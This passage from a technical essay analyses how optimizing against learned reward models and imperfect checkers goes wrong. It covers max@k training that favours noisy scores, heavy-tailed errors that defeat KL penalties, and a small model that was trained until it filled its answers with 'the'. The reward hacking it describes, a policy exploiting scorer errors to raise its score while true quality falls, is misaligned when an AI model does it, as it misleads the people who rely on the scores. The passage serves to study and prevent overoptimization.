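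The exploration argument has the same weakness. A method that can raise the probability of a rare option worth 1.0 will also raise the probability of a rare option that the reward model scores at 1.0 but that is worth only 0.3.

### How noisy scores raise max@k

The Gaussian formulas for selection show how large this effect can be. With both means at 0 and σV = 1, the scores have standard deviation s = √(1 + σX²). The highest of eight scores averages 1.42s, and the output with that score has an average value of 1.42/s.

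| Standard deviation of the error, σX | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| max@8 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 2.01 | 3.18 |
| Average score of the top tenth | 1.75 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 3.92 |
| Exponential utility, η = 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| True reward of the top-scored of eight | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 0.64 |

When σX rises from 0.5 to 2, max@8 doubles and the true reward of the selected output halves. The mean score doesn't change, so training on the mean doesn't push σX up or down. Training on max@k pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores erratically.

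Here σX is the spread of errors across the policy's outputs. A policy could increase it by producing more outputs of a kind that the reward model judges inaccurately, such as those in an unusual format. The incentive to do this grows as the scores get noisier. Increasing σX raises max@8 at a rate of 1.42σX/s, while increasing the spread of true rewards raises it at a rate of 1.42/s. At σX = 2, the first rate is twice the second.

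Training on max@8 can even favor a change that lowers average quality if it also makes the scores noisier. For example, a change to the policy might raise σX from 0.5 to 2 and lower the true reward of every output by 1.5. Max@8 rises from 1.59 to 1.68, so training favors the change, but the true reward of the selected output falls from 1.27 to −0.86, which is worse than a randomly chosen output from the original policy. Independent normal errors never cause such a decline when best-of-N samples from a fixed policy, however large N becomes, but they do here because training changes how noisy the scores are. Training on the mean would not favor the change, since the average score falls by 1.5.

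This calculation assumes that the policy can reach such outputs and that the gain in max@8 outweighs any KL penalty. Experiments are needed to measure how far real language models can increase the spread of a reward model's errors.

### Final selection by the score or by a true test

The harm also depends on how the system chooses its final output. If it picks the output with the highest reward-model score, the last row of the table applies. If it uses a true test, the user receives the output with the highest true reward of the eight, which averages 1.42 for every value of σX. For instance, a developer might use a quick score in training but run a complete set of tests to choose among the finished programs, so noise in the training score would do no harm at that final step.

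A true test can't restore quality lost in training. After the change that lowers every output's true quality by 1.5, the truly best of eight outputs is worth −0.08, down from 1.42. Selecting by score would give −0.86.

A true reward is more useful if it also guides training. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) distinguish the verifier score used to select an output from the true reward that output earns. Their objective is the expected true reward of the selected output. In the Gaussian example, this expected reward is 1.42/s, which falls as the errors spread out. The incentive therefore reverses, and training favors outputs that the verifier scores accurately. Chow and colleagues accordingly say that using the true reward lets the policy tolerate verifier errors. But the method needs true rewards during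 training, and these are usually missing where developers rely on a reward model.

Their results also show how often a fallible verifier can miss a correct answer when one is available. For a small Gemma model on math problems, their methods raised pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct, from 60.0% to 67.0%. When a verifier had to choose one of the 32, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%.

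### Imperfect checkers

Pass@k training mostly uses math and code, where a program checks the answer, so there is no learned reward to exploit. But checkers also make mistakes, and more attempts give more chances for a wrong answer to pass. If a checker passes 1% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, it will pass at least one of 64 wrong answers with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%.

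False passes often aren't independent. If a set of tests omits one case, a program that fails only in that case passes every time, and 64 copies of it are no more likely to produce a false pass than one. The chance of a false pass among the first 64 answers may then be well below 47%. However, training can exploit a recurring error, since the policy receives full reward whenever it repeats the faulty program.

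Pass@k training also gives the most weight to the passes that are most likely to be false. Zhang and colleagues show that a passing output has weight k(1 − w)^(k−1) in the gradient, where w is the policy's pass rate on that problem. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. On a problem that the policy truly solves half the time, about 1% of the passes are false, and at k = 8 each pass has a weight of 0.06. On a problem that it truly solves 0.5% of the time, two-thirds of the passes are false, and each pass has a weight of 7.2. A pass on the harder problem counts about 120 times as much, whereas training on the mean would give both the same weight.

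Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers have mostly used ordinary training. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three random seeds and six benchmarks. Accurate rewards gave a pass@32 of 70.1%. Wrongly failing 10% of correct answers lowered it to 69.3%, while wrongly passing 10% of incorrect answers lowered it to 67.7%, a drop about three times as large. With the same rate of false passes, a second method, which adds a bonus for variety among passing outputs, lost 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for GRPO. Encouraging exploration did not increase the damage in this case, but the method does not optimize pass@k.

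More severe errors can hurt performance over repeated attempts more than on a single attempt. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained only on incorrect answer labels. On one of the easier math benchmarks, it did about as well as the untrained model with a single attempt, but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

If developers know a checker's error rates, they can correct the rewards for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) simulates a checker that wrongly passes 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly fails 20% of correct ones. One correction subtracts 0.1 from the reward and divides the result by 0.7, so a pass counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14. The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. GRPO with this correction reached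 a pass@8 close to what it reached with accurate rewards.

The same correction would not fix training that takes the maximum of the corrected rewards, because the maximum is still subject to the optimizer's curse. Eight wrong answers have a 57% chance of containing at least one false pass, so their highest corrected reward averages 0.67 when it should be 0. For pass@k, training can instead use 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…(1 − R_k), where each R is a corrected reward. This formula equals the maximum when pass-or-fail rewards are accurate. With corrected rewards, the formula is still correct on average, provided that the checker's mistakes are independent and its error rates are known.

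### Evidence on learned rewards

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same language model on the mean and on max@k against the same learned reward model, and then compares true reward. Such an experiment could also measure whether the spread of errors grows faster under max@k, as the Gaussian calculation predicts. Zhang and colleagues define max@k broadly enough to include learned human preferences, but they evaluate it on math reasoning. Takashiro and colleagues list noisy rewards among the conditions under which their method still needs testing.

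*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports two runs in which the reward for programming problems came from a model judge instead of executed tests. In one run, the judge's reward rose while the reward from executed tests fell. The two rewards were measured on different sets of problems, and the paper cautions that the results don't establish a particular mechanism. Both runs used the same objective but different judges, so they can't show whether a risk-seeking objective would have made the decline worse.

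The closest comparison, in *InfAlign*, favors giving the best outputs more weight. Balashankar and colleagues replaced each score with its quantile u among 100 outputs from the base policy and trained on e^(10u), which gives far more weight to the highest quantiles. They evaluated the results with a larger model, whose judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time. In best-of-4 comparisons with the base policy, their model's win rate was up to 3% higher than that of the best competing method for helpfulness, and up to 8% higher for summaries.

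This experiment tests only a mild form of the problem. Best-of-4 is weak selection, and the judge was trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model, so it may share some of the reward model's errors. Using quantiles also limits the effect of any single error. An output that scores far above the others gets a quantile of 1, the same as one that barely beats them. Max@k on the raw scores would count the full margin.

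## When stronger selection stops raising true quality

In the Gaussian model, picking the best-scored output from a larger sample always raises true reward, though more and more slowly. This result assumes that very large errors are extremely rare and that an output's error is independent of its quality. If either assumption fails, true reward can level off or fall, sometimes below that of a randomly chosen output.

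### Why the tail of the error matters

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model's errors are independent of quality. To score above 5, a good output needs an error above 4, while a bad one needs an error above 5. The share of good outputs above this threshold therefore depends on how much rarer errors above 5 are than errors above 4.

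If the errors are standard normal, an error above 4 is 110 times as likely as one above 5, so 99% of the outputs above the threshold are good. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, an error above 4 is only 2.7 times as likely as one above 5, and this ratio is the same at every threshold. If an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1, an error above 4 is only twice as likely as one above 5, and the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

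| Distribution of the error | Good outputs among scores above 2 | Above 5 | Above 10 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 87% | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, 1/x³ | 89% | 66% | 58% | 50% |

At a threshold of 2, the power-law errors look the least harmful of the three. At higher thresholds, the outputs selected with these errors become no better than a random sample.

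A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability F̄(x) of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) F̄(x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Power-law, lognormal and Student's t distributions are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, with the exponential at the boundary between the two classes.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version of this table for best-of-N, assuming that true reward is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As N grows, the true reward of the selected output approaches the highest possible value if the errors are normal, a plateau if their tail is exponential, and the average without selection if their tail is heavy. The proof compares two explanations for a very high score, a better output or a larger error. A better output is the more plausible explanation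 when slightly larger errors are far less likely, but if they are almost equally likely, the score is almost no evidence of quality.

Kwa and colleagues prove related results for true reward with no upper limit. They model selection as keeping only outputs that score above a threshold t, again with X and V independent. Their light-tailed result assumes that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, goes to zero as t rises. The average true reward of the selected outputs then grows without limit. This happens because, for any level c, an output with true reward below c needs an error above t − c to pass, while one with true reward above c + 1 passes with an error of t − c − 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare relative to the smaller one, so the share of selected outputs with true reward below c goes to zero.

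In the heavy-tailed version, average true reward returns to its value before selection. The errors must be slightly more than heavy-tailed: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them must almost always account for nearly all of it. The tail of V must also be lighter than that of X by a factor that grows faster than t. The proof groups outputs by true reward. For moderate values of V, the tail of X is so flat that selection barely changes how common each value is. Extreme values of V are too rare to affect the average.

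These results hold in the limit as N grows, so true reward can keep rising until N is large. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with V twice as spread out as the error. With lognormal or Student's t errors, true reward peaked at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases and at a much larger N in the sixth. Gui and colleagues simulated N up to 512. True reward began to fall within that range for Student's t errors with up to six degrees of freedom, but was still rising for errors with thirty, whose tail is heavy but holds little probability. The theorem implies that true reward would eventually fall there too.

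### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

A KL penalty can fail when the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction raises the probability of a few extreme outputs. Suppose an output scores above x with probability 1/x³. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000, and these outputs average 1,500. Raising their probabilities by the same factor until they make up 1% of the policy's outputs adds about 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. The policy could instead give a total probability of 0.001% to outputs that score above a million. This would also add about 15 to the average score, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

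In general, the construction gives probability c/t to outputs that score above t. This raises the average score by at least about c, and the divergence is at most about

(c/t) log(1/F̄(t)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises, for any c. For exponentially distributed scores, log(1/F̄(t)) equals t, so the divergence stays near c nats. For normally distributed scores, the divergence increases with t.

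When applied to language models, the theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts can be produced by some set of next-token probabilities, so a language model can in principle follow the constructed policy.

Such a policy gains almost no true reward if V is light-tailed under the base policy, because moving the average of a light-tailed variable far requires a substantial KL divergence. If V is normal with standard deviation 1, for example, moving its average by d requires at least d²/2 nats. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can therefore have changed average true reward by at most 0.024, while its score rose by 15. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The result doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality.

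The formula for the optimal policy, π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β)/Z, also fails here. With heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum. This doesn't establish what training will do. Kwa and colleagues point out that their low-divergence policies are one family among many that score well, and that training might find others that also have a high true reward. They suspect that a cap on the divergence would lead to low true reward, because once the average score is large, making the exploits more extreme raises it more than improving the ordinary outputs does. They support this with a simplified model but don't prove it.

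They also demonstrated the failure by training a small Pythia language model with an artificial error in its reward. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training algorithm adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the score passed one billion. The experiment shows that training can find such outputs, although clipping the reward would have prevented this failure.

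The penalty works much better when the tails are light and the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues state that if V and X are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. They don't list independence as an assumption in the theorem, but they say in their discussion that it is needed.

One argument splits the policy's outputs at the median score, but the formula for the optimal policy gives a shorter one. The score U is the true reward V plus the error X, so the policy's weight on each output, exp(U/β), equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the base policy, the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, and the average true reward is the same as if training had used V itself with the same β. When V and X are both standard normal, the average true reward is 1/β and the average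 score is 2/β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 then raises the average true reward from 2 to 10 and the average score from 4 to 20.

This argument requires Z to be finite at every β, which is true for normal errors but not for exponential ones. If errors are exponential with mean 1, Z is infinite when β is 1 or less. The theorem therefore requires tails lighter than any exponential, which is stricter than the usual definition of a light tail.

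### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) restate it in terms of the correlation between the measure and the goal among the items with the highest measured values. In the weak form of the law, this correlation goes to zero, so further selection is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative, so further selection does harm. They call the law "infinite" if the average value of the goal falls without limit.

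When errors are exponentially distributed, average true reward can level off as selection gets stronger. Suppose true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors have a mean of 0.2. Keeping the top 20% of outputs by score raises average true reward from 0.50 to 0.81. Keeping only the top thousandth also gives 0.81, because every output in the top 20% scores above 1, and above 1 a higher score indicates only a larger error.

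El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the strong form of Goodhart's law when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. They warn that keeping less than about the top half of items may then be unsafe, even when the measure has an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal. This rule of thumb applies only to thick-tailed errors.

Their treatment of normal errors shows why correlation can mislead. When true reward V and error X are both standard normal, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.71 over all outputs, 0.30 among the top 1% by score and 0.19 among the top millionth. They describe this slow decline as a very weak form of the law. But average true reward rises from 1.88 in the top 1% to 3.50 in the top millionth. The correlation falls because the selected scores lie close together, so differences in error account for more of the variation in true reward.

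Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign" because the correlation disappears but the goal keeps rising to its maximum. They also change the other definitions, so that the law is weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong only if the goal falls to its minimum. An independent heavy-tailed error that returns true reward to its ordinary average can therefore be an example of the strong form in the 2024 paper and of the weak form in the 2025 one.

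### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret because they included one outlier and were more spread out at the extremes than a normal distribution, but they were still consistent with a light tail.

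Random samples rarely include the most extreme outputs, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring texts by changing tokens step by step. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the Llama model, and its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and an average score only 0.026 higher. Discarding low-scoring outputs would raise the average score far more at the same divergence. The heavy-tailed construction requires texts with enormous scores and probabilities that aren't too small, and they found none in their search.

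These 2024 results are limited because 16,000 samples provide little evidence about outputs that occur less than once in 16,000, and a search can miss a high-scoring text among the vast number possible. The tests also measured the tail of the score, while the theorems about true reward concern the tail of the error. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, since extreme errors would otherwise have to be offset by extreme values of V, but it doesn't show whether the errors depend on quality.

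Later work offers little direct evidence on the error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, so its training experiments add heavy tails artificially. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the upper tail of each prompt's score distribution to decide how cautiously to select. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so it measures how densely they cluster near 1, which again isn't the tail of the error.

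Gui and colleagues compared evidence from reward scores with labeled correctness across 13 reward models and five tasks. The spread of the highest scores was worse than chance at predicting where a limit on N would improve accuracy, so a developer who inspects only the scores could miss cases where the highest-scored outputs are bad.

### Light tails are not enough

A light-tailed error can still ruin selection if bad outputs have the most variable scores. Suppose 99.9% of a policy's outputs have scores equal to their true reward, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 0.1% are exploits, with a true reward of −2 and normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The scores in both groups are light-tailed, and so is the error. Over all outputs, score and true reward have a correlation of 0.99.

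| Outputs scoring above | Share of all outputs | Exploits among them | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 1% | 2.39 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 11% | 3.42 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 0.012% | 74% | 5.09 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 99% | 6.24 | −1.96 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 improves the outputs. Raising it to 4 makes them worse than a random sample, because a score of 4 is four standard deviations above average for an ordinary output but only 1.33 standard deviations above average for an exploit. Keeping only outputs that score above 3 corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.5 nats, and keeping only those above 4 corresponds to 9.0 nats. Both values are within the range that best-of-N reaches with about a thousand to sixty thousand samples.

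A KL penalty doesn't prevent the reversal, because as β falls, the gain in score from exploits eventually exceeds the penalty. At β = 1, exploits make up 5% of the optimal policy's outputs, and average true reward is 0.84, close to its peak. At β = 0.8, exploits make up 34% of outputs and average true reward drops to 0.14. At β = 0.7, the figures are 78% and −1.24.

The formula for the optimal policy gives a general rule for when such a decline begins. As 1/β increases, average true reward changes at the rate

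d E[V] / d(1/β) = Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X),

where the variance and covariances describe the outputs of the current optimal policy, not those of the base policy. Independent errors remain independent as β falls, so the last term stays at zero and true reward never declines. With dependent errors, true reward falls whenever the covariance between quality and error is negative and larger in size than the variance in quality. In the example, the covariance between score and true reward starts near 1, reaches zero near β = 1 and then turns negative. A high correlation on ordinary samples therefore doesn't guarantee that more training will help.

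*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. The effect of the spurious part depends on how it varies with true quality. In an example with two outputs, training lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

### When the spread of errors depends on quality

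Removing bias at every level of quality doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true reward V is standard normal and every output with V between −1 and 1 has a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The other outputs have no error. A very high score almost always belongs to one of the noisy outputs, whose true reward can't exceed 1. Among these, the weight of an output with true reward v grows like exp(tv/4) as the threshold t rises, so the selected outputs concentrate near v = 1. Average true reward therefore approaches 1, not 0 as the paper prints. With independent normal errors, it would grow without limit.

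Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for best-of-N when true reward is bounded and the errors are normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation that depends on true reward. If the errors are widest at one level of true reward, the selected output's true reward approaches that level as N grows. If the worst outputs have the widest errors, best-of-N eventually returns them. In one of their simulations, where true reward ranged from −1.73 to 1.73, the selected output's true reward fell 1.94 points from its peak and ended below that of random selection. In another case where best-of-N failed, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

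With normal distributions, the higher average can matter more at ordinary scores, but the larger spread of errors always matters more at extreme scores. The log-probability of a score s contains the term −s²/(2σ²), so the advantage of a larger standard deviation σ grows with the square of s, while the advantage of a higher average grows only in proportion to s.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply this reasoning to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. If μ_c > μ_w, choosing the better-scored of two answers improves accuracy. If also σ_w > σ_c, accuracy eventually falls to zero as N grows. They estimate that the highest wrong score catches up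 with the highest correct score at about

N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, a gap of 1 between the averages gives an N of 7, while a gap of 2 gives about 3,000. The formula roughly estimates when the reversal happens, but it doesn't give the exact N with the highest accuracy. It leaves out how common correct answers are, for instance.

Majka and El-Mhamdi claim that dependence doesn't change the outcome when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. The rare-exploit example contradicts this as a general statement. What they prove is narrower: V and X are jointly normal, and V has the larger variance. Average true reward among outputs scoring above a high threshold m is then approximately

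m × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

When V has the larger variance, the numerator is always positive, so true reward rises. Otherwise, the numerator can be negative even in the normal case. If Var(V) is 1, Var(X) is 4 and the covariance is −1.5, true reward falls by a quarter of a point for every point the score rises. Jointly normal variables have a straight-line relationship, so true reward can't first rise and then fall. The reward model in this example would lower true reward even when choosing between two outputs.

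When the error depends on the goal, a lighter error tail can also make the result of selection worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal is never below zero and the largest errors go to the outputs with the lowest goal values. Selection then drives the average goal toward zero. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², outputs scoring above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001, because with a lighter tail a large error is stronger evidence that the output is bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the average goal can fall without limit if the error's tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest, even when the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal.

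### Signs of dependence in real reward models

Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall as they optimized against learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably happened because error and quality were dependent, since the tails they measured looked light and independent light-tailed errors would not cause a decline. They acknowledge that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones they tested.

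Yano and colleagues found the pattern of averages and variances that would cause such a reversal. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of math and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. The main exception to the variance pattern was one of the Skywork reward models. Separating correct answers from wrong ones measures dependence more directly than examining the tail of all scores combined.

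The reversal doesn't always happen. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of them, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as answers overall. All six exceptions came from a benchmark of short programming problems.

Tests with small N can also miss a problem that appears at larger N. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change the average true reward of best-of-10 by at most 1% of the range of possible rewards, but can change that of best-of-1,000 by as much as 63%. A set of labeled answers can therefore show whether accuracy has begun to fall at values of N up to the size of the set, but it can't rule out a decline at larger N.

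Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default and that no one can find the breaking point in advance. The mathematics supports their caution about extrapolating, since two reward models can behave identically up to any given N and differently afterwards. It doesn't establish that harm is the default, because whether harm occurs depends on how a particular reward model's errors vary with quality.

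## Where reward models go wrong among their highest scores

Researchers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better output the higher score. Accuracy counts a mistake between two mediocre outputs as heavily as a mistake between two excellent ones. Optimization soon moves past the mediocre outputs, so a reward model with high accuracy can still be a poor guide if its mistakes are concentrated among its highest scores.

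### Why mistakes are likely near the top

Developers usually collect comparisons between a language model's outputs, few of which are excellent. If both outputs in a pair are random draws, only one pair in 10,000 has two outputs from the top 1%, so a dataset of 50,000 comparisons contains about five such pairs. Those few labels also carry little information. When two outputs differ by 0.2 points of true reward, a judge under the Bradley-Terry model picks the better one only 55% of the time.

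Stronger language models can supply excellent examples, but a reward model trained on them may learn to recognize the stronger model's style. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that adding 5,000 such responses to 5,000 of the policy's own did not make a Bradley-Terry reward model better at guiding the policy. They note that other groups have succeeded with far more data, up to 20 million high-quality samples, but specialized fields such as medicine rarely have that much.

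Where examples are scarce, a reward model extends the trends it learned from ordinary outputs, such as the preference for longer answers. Suppose extra detail improves answers up to 600 words and tires the reader after that. If few answers in the training data exceed 600 words, the reward model is trained mostly on cases where longer answers are better, and it may give its highest scores to very long ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making outputs longer, while output length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

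Training also moves the policy toward outputs unlike those in the comparisons. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, attribute much of overoptimization to this shift, because the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes. Their method feeds the policy's internal representations into the reward model and updates a small part of the reward model throughout training. It raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. But the updates use no new human labels and instead treat the highest-scored output in each group as the preferred one, so if that output is overrated, the update reinforces the mistake.

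### How heavily training leans on the top

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about how errors in different parts of the scale affect a policy trained with a KL penalty. They assume that the true reward V and the score U are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, and that the score is a fixed function of true reward, U = f(V). An output's score is then also its quantile u, and the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). The average true reward is

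E[V] = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the output at score quantile u. Since V is evenly spread, this average is also the win rate, the probability that the policy's output beats a random one from the base policy. The KL divergence depends only on β and is the same for every f, so the theorem compares reward models at equal distance from the base policy.

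The factor e^(u/β) grows steeply with u when β is small. The top tenth of outputs by score makes up 15% of the optimal policy's outputs at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1, compared with 65% for best-of-10. Maximizing a plain average score with a weak KL penalty therefore produces outputs from the top tenth about as often as best-of-10 does, although the objective gives no extra weight to high scores.

Normally distributed scores give much the same result as evenly spread ones, though heavy-tailed scores would not. With evenly spread scores, β = 0.1 gives a divergence of 1.3 nats, and the policy takes 63% of its outputs from the top tenth. A policy optimized against normally distributed scores also takes 63% from the top tenth at that divergence. The β that gives this divergence depends on the scale of the scores, so the divergence is the better measure of how far optimization has gone.

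Assuming that the score is a fixed function of true reward is less realistic, because two equally good outputs would then always get the same score, which rules out random error. But the formula holds without this assumption. All outputs with the same score get the same factor, so f⁻¹(u) can stand for the average true reward of the outputs at score quantile u.

### What mistakes at the top cost

Zhang and colleagues use the formula to calculate win rates for reward models that reverse the order of outputs within the top or bottom fraction c. They report that when the top fraction is reversed, the win rate can look acceptable at a small divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. They conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from inaccuracy among high-quality outputs, especially from failing to tell excellent outputs from great ones.

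Under the formula, such a failure can lower the win rate by at most c compared with a perfect reward model, because reversing the top fraction c only exchanges outputs whose true rewards lie between 1 − c and 1. As β approaches zero, the policy settles on the highest-scoring output, whose true reward is 1 − c. The table applies the formula to several kinds of mistake, including one that Zhang and colleagues do not consider, in which the worst 1% of outputs score above all the others.

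| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Win rate at β = 1 (0.04 nats) | β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | β = 0.01 (3.6 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 58% | 90% | 99% |
| Top 10% reversed | 99% | 58% | 89% | 91% |
| Top 50% reversed | 75% | 56% | 60% | 51% |
| Top 90% reversed | 19% | 46% | 20% | 11% |
| Bottom 90% reversed | 19% | 47% | 64% | 99% |
| Worst 1% scored highest | 98% | 58% | 81% | 37% |

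When the reward model reverses the ranking of the top tenth of outputs, overoptimization is mild: the win rate peaks at about 92.5% near β = 0.04, then falls toward 90% as the penalty weakens further. For such a reversal to bring the win rate below 50%, it would have to cover more than half of all outputs, a much larger error than misordering only the best ones.

A reward model that ranks the worst 1% of outputs highest causes a collapse, even though it still orders 98% of pairs correctly. The result depends on the true quality of the top-scoring outputs, and a reward model can fail there by scoring bad outputs too highly. Zhang and colleagues are right in this sense about the importance of the top of the scale, but their emphasis on distinguishing excellent from great outputs is too narrow.

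Average accuracy predicts very little in this table. Two of the reward models each order only 19% of pairs correctly, but as the penalty weakens, one becomes almost as good a guide as a perfect model while the other becomes a disastrous one.

The top matters this much only under strong optimization. At β = 0.1, reversing the ranking of the bottom 90% of outputs lowers the win rate by 26 points, while reversing the top 10% lowers it by one point. Zhang and colleagues' second conclusion, that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough, holds for the top 10% only when the policy draws nearly all its outputs from that group.

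### An accurate model that promises an illusory gain

Confidence in the highest scores can also be misplaced when a simple model fits nearly all of its data well. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a single choice t between 0 and 1, which could be the length of an answer as a fraction of the maximum. The true value of the choice rises linearly from 0 to a peak, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen values of t fits a straight line through the origin.

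If the peak has a value of 1 and lies at t = 0.99, the fitted line has a slope of 0.995. It explains 96% of the variance in true value and orders 99% of pairs correctly. But the line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts a value of 0.995 and the true value is 0. Choosing t = 1 is therefore worse than choosing at random, which gives a value of 0.5 on average. Moving the peak closer to 1 can make the model's average error arbitrarily small, while the predicted value at t = 1 approaches 1 and the true value stays at 0.

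Best-of-N with this model gives good results at N = 10, where the selected option has an average true value of 0.87, but that average falls to 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.10 at N = 1,000.

Fitting the same kind of model to fresh data gives the same line, so a second estimate doesn't correct the forecast here as it would if the errors were purely random. Bastani and colleagues call the cause misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters matches the true relationship. In another example, they show that a flexible enough model can fail in the same way if its training method pulls estimates toward zero where data are scarce, as methods for preventing overfitting often do.

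In one simulated program for assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could improve employment over a random one. Standard methods, which use a fitted model to predict how people would have fared elsewhere, still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates from such methods range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that the real gains were false, and one of the original research teams has since supported its claims with estimates that don't rely on a fitted model.

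Researchers often trust a model because it predicts accurately. Bastani and colleagues found 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two measured the improvement with such a model, and 25 of those 53 justified this by citing the model's predictive accuracy.

### Failures that score like successes

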